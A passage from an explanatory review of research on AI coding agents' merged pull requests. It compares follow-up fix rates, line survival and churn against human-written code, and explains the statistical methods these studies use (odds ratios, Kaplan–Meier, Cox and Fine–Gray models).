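Takerngsaksiri and colleagues started from the merge instead. For each merged PR, which they call P, they looked for a later PR, Q, that repaired it. Q became a candidate if it passed four filters:

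1. The project merged Q into the same repository after P, within 30 days.
2. AIDev's task-type label marks Q as a fix.
3. Q changes at least one file that P changed.
4. At least one of the shared files is more than boilerplate. Changelogs, generated files and lockfiles (lists of exact dependency versions) change in nearly every PR, so sharing one means little.

Suppose the library merges 40 more PRs in the month after PR 212 adds the loan button, and AIDev labels nine of them as fixes. Four of the nine change a file that PR 212 also changed, but one of those shares only the changelog, which leaves three candidates. Only the one that corrects the due dates is a follow-up fix to PR 212. The other two repair a layout fault on the loans page and a spelling mistake in an old help text, both of which were there before the button.

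To separate real fixes from coincidences like these, two of the researchers labeled 50 candidate pairs and agreed on 45. They used these 45 to develop a language-model judge (Claude Opus 4.8), which read each pair's titles, descriptions, commit messages and diffs of the shared files. The judge then labeled the remaining 2,510 pairs for agents' merges and 2,206 for people's. One of the researchers checked it against 100 new pairs, half from each group. In each half, 27 of the 30 pairs it had labeled as fixes were real fixes, a precision of 90%.

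A pair counted as a verified fix if Q repaired a defect, a regression, or wrong or incomplete behavior that P had introduced or left behind. Defects, omissions and unrequested behavior could all qualify, so the fix rate does not distinguish between them.

Of the 6,774 merged agent PRs in the study, 4,505 had a full 30 days of follow-up. Of these, 1,032 (22.9%) had at least one candidate fix, and 203 (4.5%) had a verified one. Annotators confirmed 14 of the 203, and the judge confirmed the other 189. Subtracting a tenth of the judge's 189 to account for its errors leaves about 184, or 4.1%.

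Four out of five merges with a candidate fix therefore had no verified fix. Any study that counts later fixes to the same file without checking them could be wrong by a similar factor. Kraishan's revert rates have the same weakness because they are based on later commits to a single file.

The correction to 4.1% accounts only for pairs that the judge wrongly accepted. The judge also rejected about 2,300 of the agents' pairs. If 2% of those were real fixes, it missed about 46, compared with the 263 verified pairs behind the 203 merges. The filters also miss fixes, including any made after 30 days, in other files, or in PRs labeled as something else. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues therefore treat their verified rates as minimums.

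Codex had the highest verified rate, 5.5%, compared with 3.7% for Devin and 3.5% for Copilot, but it had the lowest revert rate in both Kraishan's and Gupta's data. The way people use Codex may explain part of this. Its median merged PR had one commit, compared with three for Devin and four for Copilot, which suggests that developers often merge Codex's first attempt and ask for corrections in a new PR. With Copilot, more corrections happen before the merge, where this method doesn't count them. The PRs also come from different repositories and months, so the rates are only a rough guide to the agents' relative quality.

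### Comparing agents' merges with people's

For the comparison with people, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues used only merges that could be followed for 30 days before 28 June 2025, when the human data end. Of the agents' 2,012 merges, 74 (3.68%) had a verified fix, compared with 95 of people's 4,063 (2.34%). The crude odds ratio is

$$\frac{74/1938}{95/3968} \approx 1.59$$

This pools all repositories, which can be misleading. In the invented example below, merges by agents and people need fixes at the same rate within each of two repositories, but agents do most of their work in the one with the higher rate.

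| Repository | Agents' merges later fixed | People's merges later fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Busy | 40 of 400 (10%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| Quiet | 2 of 100 (2%) | 8 of 400 (2%) |
| Both together | 42 of 500 (8.4%) | 18 of 500 (3.6%) |

The crude odds ratio here is about 2.5, although the agents are no worse in either repository. To avoid this, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues used the Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio, which compares agents with people inside each repository and then combines the results:

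$$\mathrm{OR}_{MH} = \frac{\sum_i a_i d_i / n_i}{\sum_i b_i c_i / n_i}$$

For repository $i$, $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the numbers of agents' merges with and without a fix, $c_i$ and $d_i$ are the same counts for people, and $n_i$ is the total number of merges. In the example, the ratio of the two sums is exactly 1. A repository adds nothing to either sum if it has merges from only one group or if none of its merges needed a fix.

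In the real data, 218 repositories had merges from both groups, and the stratified odds ratio was 1.62 (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). This is close to the crude ratio of 1.59 because agents were not concentrated in repositories where merges generally need more fixes. The interval is wide, from a 10% increase in the odds to more than double, because there were few fixes. The judge's errors shouldn't affect the ratio much, since its precision was the same for both groups. With unverified candidates, the odds ratio was lower, at 1.41, as expected if many candidates are coincidences that occur in both groups.

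A gap in the data could still account for much of the difference. The researchers looked for fixes among the PRs in AIDev, which collected agents' PRs by searching for their markers but only sampled people's. They therefore missed any human fixes outside that sample. This affects people's merges more, because people made 89.1% of the verified fixes to those merges and only 27.4% of the fixes to agents' merges. If the sample held half of people's fixing PRs, and each missing fix belonged to a merge with no other fix, the true rates would be about 4.7% for agents and 4.4% for people, an odds ratio of about 1.06. It is unclear how complete the sample is for these repositories, so the 1.62 may be sound, but searching every later PR in the 218 repositories would give much stronger evidence.

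### When fixes arrive and which merges need them

Half of the fixes made within 30 days came in the first week, for both agents' and people's merges. The fix rate for agents' merges was already higher on the first day and reached 4.5% by day 30, compared with 2.6% for people's merges. These figures are higher than those in the direct comparison because they are Kaplan–Meier estimates, which also use merges with less than 30 days of follow-up.

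Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also asked whether anything about an agent's PR at the time of the merge predicted a later fix. Pooled across all repositories, PRs with and without a verified fix looked nearly the same, though those with a fix had spent slightly less time in review and received slightly fewer review comments and other review items.

Within a single repository, though, a PR with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of a verified fix, holding the number of files constant. Few PRs differ that much. On the study's logarithmic scale, going from four commits to eight corresponds to about 1.6 times the odds. A PR with ten times as many review items had 2.4 times the odds, while time under review made no significant difference.

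Extra commits probably don't cause faults. A task that takes an agent many attempts is likely to be hard or poorly specified, and review will miss some of its problems. Comparing all repositories at once hides the link between commits and faults, presumably because projects differ in how many commits a PR normally has.

### Who repairs agents' code

The same agent that wrote the merged change opened 69.6% of the 263 verified fixes to agents' merges. The share was 59.2% for Codex, 72.7% for Devin and 95.0% for Copilot. The agents also wrote most of the code in the fixes they opened. Excluding Codex, whose commits are mostly unmarked, their commits made up 87.4% of the average fixing PR.

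Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, appear to have found the reverse. They sampled 508 files created by Copilot, Claude Code, Devin and Cursor in 100 popular repositories, and 508 created by people in the same repositories and period. They collected every later commit to those files up to 31 January 2026, which gave each file at least six months of history. People made 83.2% of the 1,543 commits to the agents' files and 93.0% of the 1,695 commits to the files people created.

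Sawada and colleagues also classified the purpose, or intent, of each commit, using an automatic classifier that is right about 78% of the time. The categories that differed most were these:

| Intent of later commits | Agents' files | People's files |
|---|---|---|
| New feature | 21.8% | 15.1% |
| Bug fix | 11.7% | 16.8% |
| Documentation | 10.8% | 16.2% |

That is 0.36 bug fixes per file created by an agent and 0.56 per file created by a person, the opposite of what Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found. The two studies don't directly contradict each other. Sawada and colleagues looked only at newly created files, while many merges also edit existing code, and they counted any fix to a file, even if it didn't repair the original change. They also warn that people may avoid modifying agents' code because it is hard to understand, and that some of the files may be little used.

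They suggest that the many feature commits mean agents' files often don't cover all the requirements. If so, some of those commits repair omissions. But developers also add features because they have thought of something new, and a commit label doesn't show whether the original task asked for the feature.

The two authorship figures also count different things, so both could in principle be right. One covers fixes, and the other covers all later work, most of which is not fixing. Suppose an agent's code receives 100 later commits, 12 of them fixes. If agents make eight of the fixes and nine of the other commits, they make two-thirds of the fixes but only 17% of all the commits.

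Rahman and colleagues identified who made each later commit that changed lines added by merged PRs in 215 AIDev repositories. They varied the unit, the time window and the rule for recognizing an agent. People made 87.7% of the commits that modified agents' code. That share fell to 83.7% when they counted a commit as an agent's whenever its co-author line named one, so the choice of rule accounts for only a few percentage points.

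The table puts the three studies side by side.

| Study | What it counts | Follow-up | Share made by agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Verified fixing PRs | 30 days | 72.6% |
| Rahman and colleagues | All follow-up PRs, Devin's code | 30 days | 25.5% |
| Rahman and colleagues | All follow-up PRs, other agents' code | 30 days | 13.3% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Commits changing agents' lines | At least 5 months | 12.3% |
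| Sawada and colleagues | Commits to agents' files | At least 6 months | 16.8% |

A shorter window raises the agents' share for Devin, which tends to return to its own code quickly. Its median time to do so was 2.8 days, compared with 42 days for Copilot. In a sample of 20 such commits by Devin, 14 continued the original PR's task or did the next one in a series. But people did most of the follow-up work in every window and by every unit that Rahman and colleagues tried. The agents' highest share was 29.9%, for follow-up PRs to Devin's code within a week.

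When an agent made a follow-up PR, it was nearly always the agent that had written the original code. Within 30 days, this was true of all 71 agent-made follow-up PRs to Devin's code and 65 of the 73 to other agents' code, probably because developers keep using the same tool. The 69.6% may therefore reflect people asking their usual agent to fix a fault they had noticed, more than agents monitoring their own work.

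The calculation that reconciles the two headline figures works only if agents specialize in fixes, and Rahman and colleagues' data don't show that. Language models classified 14% to 16% of agents' changes to Devin's code as corrections, compared with 23% to 26% of people's changes. Since there were 88 agent commits and 529 human ones, agents made only about a tenth of the corrections, compared with about three-quarters of Devin's verified fixes in Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' data.

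Rahman and colleagues think the difference comes from counting verified fixes instead of all follow-up work, but they could not test this. AIDev's incomplete sample of human PRs probably contributes too. Rahman and colleagues followed the lines through each repository's history, so they could see people's commits that AIDev left out. If AIDev included only half of people's fixing PRs, the same agent's share of verified fixes would fall from 69.6% to about 55%, and if it included a quarter, to about 38%. People do most of the later work on agents' code. Agents seem to do a larger share of the quick repairs to their own merges, but 69.6% is probably too high.

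### Hotfixes and delivery metrics

People who run the software care whether a fault had already reached users. The follow-up fixes counted so far include both a spelling correction made before a release and an emergency repair to a live website. Researchers can use several signs to identify hotfixes, but none is reliable alone.

- **Branch names.** In a common branching scheme called git-flow, developers make urgent repairs on a branch that starts from the released code and has a name beginning with hotfix/. Teams that deploy straight from their main code often have no such branches.
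- **Labels.** A PR or issue may carry a label such as "hotfix", "regression" or "critical". Projects use these words differently, and some label every small fix a hotfix.
- **Copies to release branches.** Projects that support older versions copy important fixes onto the branch for each one, usually with `git cherry-pick`. One option of that command adds the original commit's identifier to the message. A fix copied to three branches appears four times in the repository, so researchers need that identifier to avoid counting it four times.
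- **Incident links.** The PR may refer to an incident, a recorded failure of the running system. This is the best evidence, because someone has usually investigated the cause, but most companies keep these records private.

All of these show that a repair was urgent, but most don't show which merge it repaired, so the researcher still has to trace back from the fix or search forward from the merge. Hotfixes are harder to trace than ordinary fixes because the fastest repair is often to switch something off. If the library's download is crashing the loans page, the developer may hide the button by editing a settings file that the agent never touched. SZZ would then trace the bug to the last change to that setting, and a search for later fixes to the files the agent changed would miss the hotfix.

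Companies that track failures often use metrics from DORA, a Google research program on how teams deliver software. Its change failure rate is the share of deployments (releases of new code to the running system) that cause a failure needing immediate intervention, such as a hotfix or a rollback to the previous version. Its deployment rework rate is the share of deployments that were unplanned and made because of an incident. Suppose a team makes 50 deployments in a month. Two of them break the site, and three others are hotfixes, one for the first failure and two for the second. The change failure rate is 2 in 50, or 4%, and the rework rate is 3 in 50, or 6%.

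Neither metric shows whether an agent was responsible. A deployment may contain ten merged PRs, only one of them by an agent, so the team has to trace a failure to a particular merge to know whether the agent's PR caused it. The rates also aren't comparable with the fix rates above, which are shares of merges. If the team's 50 deployments contained 200 merges and a different merge caused each failure, 4% of deployments failed but only 1% of merges did.

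The studies by Takerngsaksiri, Sawada, Mazloomzadeh, Rahman and their colleagues all count repairs without separating out fixes to software already in use, so they give no rate of hotfixes caused by agents. Another public study may have measured that rate, but doing so is difficult with public repositories. Many contain code libraries, which their developers release for others to install and don't run themselves, so there are no deployments or incidents to record. A company with its own deployment and incident records could measure the rate by linking each hotfix to the PR it repairs, then compare agents' PRs with people's in the same codebase.

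## How long agent-written lines last

The fix that corrects the library's due dates changes two of the 60 lines in the loan button's PR. A count of reverts and fixes leaves out the other 58. Studies of line survival follow every added line until a later commit changes or deletes it, or until the data end. They include silent rewrites, which searches for reverts miss. They also include changes unrelated to a fault, such as a new feature that reworks the same lines, so why a line was changed or deleted matters as much as when.

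### Following one line through later commits

Suppose line 40 of the library's export file reads each book's due date from the database. An agent's PR added it on Monday. On Wednesday a colleague inserts 12 lines near the top of the file, which moves the due-date line to line 52. Its text hasn't changed, so it still counts as alive. On Thursday the bug fix rewrites it. The line lasted three days, and the reason for its end comes from the commit that rewrote it.

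Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked how long the lines that agents and people added to 182 repositories over about a year lasted. They replayed the later commits in order, updated each line's position as the code around it moved, and marked a line as ended when a commit touched that position. They then checked the result by running `git blame` on the final version of the code. A line survived if it was still attributed to the commit that added it.

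In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) traced lines forward from the merge with `git blame --reverse`, which reports the last commit in which each line still exists. They took the next commit to that file as the one that changed or deleted the line.

In both studies, a line no longer counts as surviving after any edit, even a one-character change. Studies also differ in how they treat moved or reformatted lines, which can change the result.

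### A survival curve for ten lines

Measuring how long lines last is difficult because most are still in the code when observation ends. Suppose the library's agent adds ten lines in three merges, and a researcher collects the data on 30 June.

| Line | Merge date | What happened by 30 June | Days under observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 May | A bug fix changed it | 3 |
| 2 | 1 May | A new feature changed it | 10 |
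| 3 | 1 May | A refactoring deleted it | 20 |
| 4 | 1 May | A bug fix changed it | 40 |
| 5, 6, 7 | 1 May | Still there | 60 |
| 8 | 31 May | Still there | 30 |
| 9, 10 | 16 June | Still there | 14 |

Six of the ten lines are still there, but 60% is too high an estimate of the share that last 60 days, because lines 8, 9 and 10 are not yet 60 days old. Dropping them leaves three survivors out of seven, or 43%, but ignores that line 8 lasted at least 30 days and lines 9 and 10 at least 14. Statisticians call such lines censored, meaning that any change to them would come after the data ends.

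The Kaplan–Meier method uses censored lines for as long as they are under observation. On each day when a line ends, the researcher works out what share of the lines then under observation got past that day. Multiplying these shares together gives the survival curve:

$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t} \left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of lines under observation just before day $t_i$, and $d_i$ is the number that ended on it.

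| Day | Lines under observation | Lines that ended | Share that got past the day | Survival so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 8/9 | 80% |
| 20 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 67% |
| 40 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 50% |

Lines 9 and 10 have left the calculation by day 20, and line 8 by day 40. An estimated half of the lines last 60 days.

The first change lowers the curve by 10 points and the last by 17, because fewer lines remain by then and each counts for more. The right-hand end of a survival curve can therefore depend on very little data. In Rahman and colleagues' curves, a drop at day 223 for one group of agents and another at day 313 for Devin each came from a single PR.

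The method also assumes that censored lines are as likely to last as the lines that stay under observation. This assumption would fail if, say, the June lines came from a newer version of the agent that wrote better code.

### What the hazard ratio compares

A researcher could draw one curve for agents' lines and one for people's. But some projects rewrite everything within months and others barely change, so the two curves might mostly show where agents work. The Cox model avoids this by comparing lines of the same age in the same repository. It describes the hazard, the rate at which lines that have reached age $t$ end at that age:

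$$h_r(t) = h_{0,r}(t)\, e^{\beta x}$$

The variable $x$ is 1 for agents' lines and 0 for people's. The baseline $h_{0,r}(t)$ is the rate for people's lines in repository $r$ and can take any shape. The hazard ratio (HR), $e^{\beta}$, is the rate for agents' lines divided by that baseline.

Researchers can estimate the hazard ratio (HR) without knowing the baseline hazard. Suppose someone changes a line in a repository that has 30 agent lines and 70 human lines of that age. If both groups are equally at risk, there is a 30% chance that the changed line is an agent's. If the HR is 1.5, the chance is $45/(45+70)$, or 39%. The estimate is the HR that best fits all the observed changes. A repository with lines from only one group doesn't affect the estimate, just as it doesn't affect the Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio.

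A hazard ratio (HR) of 1.5 means that agents' lines are changed at 1.5 times the rate of people's lines of the same age, not that 50% more of them end up changed. If 80% of people's lines last six months, then $0.80^{1.5}$, or 72%, of agents' lines do. At an HR of 0.83, the share is 83%. These conversions assume that the ratio is the same at every age. If agents' lines change sooner at first and more slowly later, a single HR is an average that doesn't accurately describe either period.

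### A line ends only once

In the example, bug fixes ended lines 1 and 4, a feature ended line 2, and a refactoring ended line 3. Line 3 no longer exists, so it can't need a bug fix later. The possible reasons for a line's ending are called competing risks, because whichever happens first rules out the others.

The cumulative incidence of bug fixes is the share of lines that end in a bug fix. For each fix, the researcher multiplies the share of lines alive just before it by the fraction of lines still under observation that it ended, then adds the results. Line 1 contributes $1.00 \times 1/10$, or 10%, and line 4 contributes $0.67 \times 1/4$, or 17%, for a total of 27%. The same calculation for the feature and the refactoring gives 23%. The two shares add up to 50%, the total drop in the survival curve.

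Treating lines 2 and 3 as censored and running Kaplan–Meier on the bug fixes alone gives 32.5%. This is too high because the method assumes that those lines could still have received bug fixes after they no longer existed.

A Cox model for bug fixes compares how fast fixes arrive among lines that still exist, while a Fine–Gray model compares the shares of all lines that end in a fix, so their hazard ratios can differ. For example, if fixes hit agents' and people's lines at the same rate but developers reformat people's lines more often, fewer human lines are left for a fix to change, and a smaller share of them end that way. The agent-to-human hazard ratio is then 1 in the Cox model and above 1 in the Fine–Gray model.

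When a line of code is removed or changed, the reason usually has little to do with that line's quality. Gurov (2026), in *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, traced the lines in 120 TypeScript projects, without separating agent-written lines from human-written ones. About 26% of lines first ended when a developer deleted the whole file or more than 20 lines of it in one commit, usually to remove a feature or module. Small local edits deleted or rewrote another 20%.

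### Xia and Miller's 182 repositories

Xia and Miller looked for projects that used agents regularly. They started with 2,860 public projects that had at least ten stars and PRs by both agents and people. They kept those with at least ten PRs from each group, at least three months of agent PRs and steady recent activity, and excluded the very largest projects. They then followed the lines merged between 1 May 2025 and 31 May 2026. The average project had 170 commits with an agent's marker and 1,861 by people.

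For each line that did not survive, the researchers classified the purpose of the commit responsible. They relied on file types and words in the commit message, and used a language model for unclear cases. As a check, one researcher labeled 100 commits by hand. The agreement score between the hand labels and the classifications, which discounts matches expected by chance, was 0.94 out of 1.

All the ratios in the table compare lines within the same repository and adjust for the kind of file.

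| How the line ended | HR, agents' lines against people's | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any change or deletion | 1.11 | 0.85 to 1.45 |
| Any corrective change | 1.49 | 1.05 to 2.12 |
| Bug fix | 1.51 | 1.06 to 2.16 |
| Security fix | 1.20 | 0.82 to 1.75 |
| Revert | 1.42 | 0.57 to 3.54 |

The overall difference could easily be due to chance. The excess of bug fixes probably isn't, though its interval starts only just above 1. The revert estimate is inconclusive, because the data are compatible with projects reverting agents' lines at anywhere from a little over half the human rate to three and a half times it. That range is too wide to show which of the revert rates that Kraishan and Gupta reported is right.

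Agents' lines can need more fixes without being changed sooner overall, because fixes are only a small share of all changes. Within 180 days of the merge, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's, or 2.4 lines instead of 1.6 in a 60-line PR like the loan button. Commits that reformat code, prepare releases or change the build affected agents' lines less often than people's, which offset some of the difference. The Fine–Gray ratio for bug fixes was 1.46, close to the Cox ratio of 1.49, so the extra fixes don't arise merely because agents' lines avoid other changes and stay exposed for longer.

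The bug-fix label applies to a whole commit, which may also tidy sound lines, so a line changed in a bug fix was not necessarily faulty. Agents might also label their work more clearly than people do. Agents made close to half of the bug-fix changes to agents' lines, and Rahman and colleagues found that their keyword rules could not classify the messages of 10.6% of the commits that changed agents' code, compared with 15.9% for people's code. If people fix bugs under vague messages, some fixes to people's code will go uncounted. Xia and Miller used a language model to classify unclear commits, which should limit this problem but may not remove it.

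The same study also has evidence that doesn't depend on commit messages, from running Semgrep, a tool that searches code for known insecure patterns, before and after each commit. Per line of source code, agents' commits introduced 1.14 times as many warnings as people's, and 1.51 times as many of the most severe kind. Semgrep raises false alarms, and insecure patterns are only one kind of fault, but the result is consistent with the data on fixes.

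### Why more agent lines survive but the hazard ratio is not lower

At the end of Xia and Miller's observation period, 75.8% of agents' lines were still there, compared with 65.6% of people's. If the hazard ratio of 1.11 were the only difference between the groups, agents' share would have been lower than people's, at about 63% ($0.656^{1.11}$). Something other than the risk to each line must account for agents' higher share. Xia and Miller don't explain it, but their study design suggests some reasons.

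Agents' lines are younger because agents became common partway through the period. Suppose later commits change 6% of the remaining lines each month, no matter who wrote them. If people's lines are seven months old and agents' lines are four and a half months old, 65% of people's lines and 76% of agents' lines are still there. This invented example reproduces the published gap with no difference in risk. The effect of age is probably smaller in real projects, since developers change code most in its first weeks. Survival curves and hazard ratios avoid this problem because they compare lines of the same age.

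Agents and people also work in different projects, which can make the overall comparison misleading, as with the busy and quiet repositories in the previous section. If most agent-written lines are in projects that rarely change their code, they can survive more often overall than people's lines, even if they survive slightly less often within every project. The HR avoids this problem by comparing lines only within a repository.

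The kind of file may matter in the same way. In the AIDev projects that Rahman and colleagues followed, 35.6% of the lines by Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code were in test files, compared with 24.1% of people's lines. Developers change test lines later than other lines, which makes agents' lines appear longer-lasting in the raw percentages. Xia and Miller's model removes at least part of this effect.

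### Unreviewed merges and the share of agent code

Although the overall HR was 1.11, developers changed agents' lines much sooner than people's in some projects and much later in others. To find out why, Xia and Miller calculated a separate HR for each of 177 projects and compared it with six of the project's characteristics. The HR was most strongly linked to the share of merged PRs that received no review. An increase of 10 percentage points in that share went with an HR about 6% higher.

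This is weaker evidence for the value of review than it seems. The HR here covers every kind of change to a line, not just fixes, and the review figure covers all of a project's PRs, including those by people. Developers who merge agents' drafts unread and polish them the next day would produce the same link even if the drafts had no faults. The estimate is also imprecise. The HR is 1.75 times as high for a project that reviews no PRs as for one that reviews every PR, with an interval from 1.01 to 3.04. The six characteristics together explain 6% of the variation between projects.

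Xia and Miller say that projects with more technical debt or weaker testing had higher hazard ratios, though neither result was statistically significant. Their figures match this for technical debt but don't seem to for testing. The multiplier for the share of changed files that are tests is 1.90, which means that projects with more test changes had higher hazard ratios, unless the researchers reversed the scale.

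The study also followed each project month by month. When the share of a project's code written by agents was 10 percentage points higher at the end of one month, the odds that a commit in the next month was corrective were about 8% higher. For a project where 20% of commits are normally corrective, that would mean about 21%. The result was nearly the same for commits made by people, so agents repairing their own work can't be the whole explanation. But the model, as described, doesn't adjust for calendar month. Agents' share of the code mostly rose over the year, so anything else that made corrective commits more common over the same months could produce this link.

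### Rahman and colleagues' 215 repositories

*Will It Survive?* is more favorable to agents. Rahman and Shihab posted the first version in January 2026 and later revised it with Begoug. The newest version follows 648,959 lines that 2,794 merged PRs added to 215 AIDev repositories. Each line has at least five months of follow-up, ending on 31 December 2025. The study excludes third-party code and files that tools generate, because projects replace these in bulk.

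The study gave every PR equal weight, however many lines it added, so that a few huge PRs wouldn't decide the result. Devin's largest PR alone contains 41.6% of the lines in Devin's sample. With this weighting, later commits had changed or deleted 28.0% of agents' lines and 34.5% of people's by the end of the year. The hazard ratio was 0.83 (0.75 to 0.93), meaning agents' lines were changed or deleted at a lower rate. When every line counted equally instead, the hazard ratio was 0.91 (0.69 to 1.20), a difference that could be due to chance.

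| Agent | PRs | HR against people's lines | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 491 | 0.69 | 0.57 to 0.84 |
| Copilot | 489 | 0.75 | 0.59 to 0.94 |
| Devin | 412 | 0.96 | 0.82 to 1.11 |
| Claude Code | 31 | 1.66 | 0.81 to 3.41 |
| Cursor | 44 | 1.81 | 0.91 to 3.60 |

The advantage comes entirely from Codex and Copilot, and it took time to appear. The hazard ratio for all agents was 1.01 in the first two weeks, 0.85 from then until day 90, and 0.65 after that. Over the first 90 days, an agent's line stayed untouched an average of only 0.8 days longer than a person's, and the interval for that difference includes zero.

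The late difference may be due more to when the PRs were merged than to the code itself. The typical PR by Codex, Copilot, Cursor or Claude Code was merged in mid-June 2025, while the typical human PR was merged in early April. Later follow-up therefore covers different months for the two groups, and a project may be busier in July than in November. When the researchers compared these four agents with people in the same repository and month, the HR was 0.96 (0.74 to 1.24). This estimate is imprecise because only 128 of the 657 combinations of repository and month contained both groups. It neither refutes nor supports the lower HR.

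Code can also survive because developers rarely change the files it is in. Adjusting for how often developers had changed each file before the merge moved the HR from 0.83 to 0.88, so about a quarter of the difference comes from agents' code being in files that change less often. Comparing only PRs with the same type of task, such as fixes with fixes, gave 0.87. The researchers also checked whether agents' lines lasted only because their faults had not yet surfaced. Of the commits that changed agents' code, 35.6% were corrective, compared with 32.5% for people's code. The difference is small, and the researchers identified corrective commits with a list of keywords that they had not checked by hand.

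The two studies may not disagree on overall survival. Xia and Miller count each line equally, so their 1.11 should be compared with Rahman and colleagues' unweighted 0.91, and the two intervals mostly overlap. The studies differ more on fixes. If agents' lines are changed at 0.83 times the human rate, and a slightly larger share of those changes are corrective, the rate of corrective changes would be around 0.9 times the human rate. This estimate is rough because one figure is for lines and the other for commits, but it is well below Xia and Miller's 1.49.

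The results may differ partly because the studies could identify different agents. Xia and Miller identified agents by names and signatures in commits, and in 2025 Codex left almost none, so they probably counted many of its lines as human. Codex had the lowest hazard ratio in Rahman and colleagues' data, so counting its lines as human would make human code appear to last longer and the remaining agents' code appear to last less long. Xia and Miller's data also run ten months later and presumably include more of Claude Code, for which Rahman and colleagues had only 31 PRs.

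### Popescu and colleagues' 111,969 pull requests

Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, used a much larger sample and a much shorter window. They collected 91,059 PRs by five agents (Codex, Claude Code, Copilot, Devin and Google's Jules) and 20,910 by people, all from June to August 2025. For the merged ones, they compared the lines a commit had added with the code three days, one week and three weeks later. They used three measures:

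- The survival rate is the share of added lines whose text is still the same at the later date.
- The churn rate is the number of lines in the same files that are new or different by then, divided by the total number of changed lines.
- The deletion rate is the number of removed lines divided by the same total.

Researchers concluded that agents' contributions are associated with more churn than people's. Rahman and colleagues, summarizing the same results, report that people's commits survived in full more often than agents', but that the differences were small.

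Whether a commit survives in full depends heavily on its size, because a change to any one line means it hasn't. The median PR in this sample changed about 60 lines if a person wrote it and 376 if Claude Code did. If each line independently had a 1 in 500 chance of changing within three weeks, a 60-line commit would have an 89% chance of surviving in full and a 376-line commit a 47% chance, even though the code is equally durable. Lines tend to change together, so the real effect of size is smaller than this, but it still lowers most agents' survival rates relative to people's. Codex is the exception, since its changes were slightly smaller than people's.

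The churn rate also counts new lines in the same files, even if the original lines don't change, so a commit to a file that is still growing gets a high rate. Depending on the agent, 52% to 76% of PRs were in repositories with no stars, compared with 40.5% of people's PRs. Many of these repositories are probably early-stage personal projects whose owners are still writing the files. Popescu and colleagues sampled people's PRs from all of GitHub, not from the repositories where the agents worked, and the comparison as described doesn't separate the effect of who wrote the code from the effect of the project. Their longest window also ends at three weeks, before the point where Rahman and colleagues began to see agents' lines last longer.

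### GitClear's two-week churn

The idea that AI-written code is disposable goes back to *Coding on Copilot* (2024), a report by Harding and Kloster of GitClear, which sells code analytics. GitClear defines churn as the share of lines that developers revert or update less than two weeks after writing them. According to Rahman and colleagues, the report covered about 153 million changed lines from 2020 to 2023 and found that churn rose as AI coding assistants spread.

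GitClear's data predate agents, and GitClear didn't know which lines a model had written. Robbes and colleagues point out in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* that its reports compared the periods before and after Copilot because there was no better signal. Anything else that changed in those years, including the mix of companies and projects in the data, would also affect the comparison. GitClear sells tools for measuring code quality, so it gains when customers worry about quality, though that doesn't make its counts wrong.

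Rahman and colleagues applied GitClear's two-week window to lines whose authorship they could trace. Within 14 days of the merge, later commits had changed 8.3% of the lines by Codex, Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code, 12.0% of Devin's and 9.6% of people's. Weighted by the number of PRs, the agents' combined figure is about 9.3%. By this measure, no larger a share of merged agent code than of people's code in the same projects was changed in mid-2025. These figures count from the merge, so they leave out lines rewritten while a PR was still open. GitClear counts from when a line is written, which can by itself make its figures higher.

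### Follow-up commits per changed line

Kraishan, whose revert rates came up earlier, measured churn in another way. He reused the 90 days of commits to each PR's most-changed file, and divided their number by the lines the PR had changed:

$$c = 100 \times \frac{\text{follow-up commits}}{\text{changed lines}}$$

The median churn was 0.5 follow-up commits per 100 changed lines for Claude Code and 5.3 for people, but nearly all of this gap comes from the difference in PR size. The median Claude Code PR in the study changed 495 lines and the median human PR 52, so these rates work out to about 2.5 and 2.8 follow-up commits per PR. Multiplying medians gives only a rough figure, but it agrees with the study's comparison of raw commit counts, in which Claude Code was only negligibly below people.

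A file doesn't get ten times as many later commits when the original change is ten times as large. The table shows the consequences.

| Changed lines in the PR | Follow-up commits in 90 days | Churn |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | 3 | 5.8 |
| 495 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 495 | 20 | 4.0 |

Three commits make the small PR look ten times as troublesome as the large one. Even with 20 commits to its main file, more than one a week, the large PR would still look more durable than the small one. It would need 26 to reach the human median of 5.3.

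The formula also divides by all the lines in the PR but counts repairs to only one file. If a 495-line PR is spread across 12 files, the formula leaves out repairs to 11 of them. This affects small PRs less, because most of their lines are often in a single file.

Codex and Devin fit the same pattern, with median PRs of 63 and 61 lines and about the same churn as people. Copilot is a partial exception. Its median PR was 76 lines, only a little larger than people's, and its files received fewer follow-up commits even before Kraishan divided by size, which agrees with its HR of 0.75 in Rahman and colleagues' data. Kraishan names size as the main confound in his study, but still concludes that none of the five agents imposes a higher maintenance burden per line than people. For Claude Code, the raw commit counts support the more modest claim that its PRs were followed by about as many commits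 as people's.

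## Why line-survival studies disagree

Xia and Miller found a hazard ratio (HR) of 1.11 for agents' lines, and Rahman and colleagues found 0.83. The two teams studied different projects, agents and months and also measured survival differently, so the results alone can't show how much of the gap comes from the code. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman and colleagues varied the measurement but kept the code fixed, reusing the 2,802 merged PRs from 215 repositories that they had collected for *Will It Survive?*. Those PRs added 854,139 lines, including third-party and generated files.

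The researchers classed Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code as human-supervised because a developer directs and reviews their work. They put Devin in a separate group because it takes on whole tasks. These labels follow the vendors' product descriptions, and the data don't show how closely anyone supervised a particular PR.

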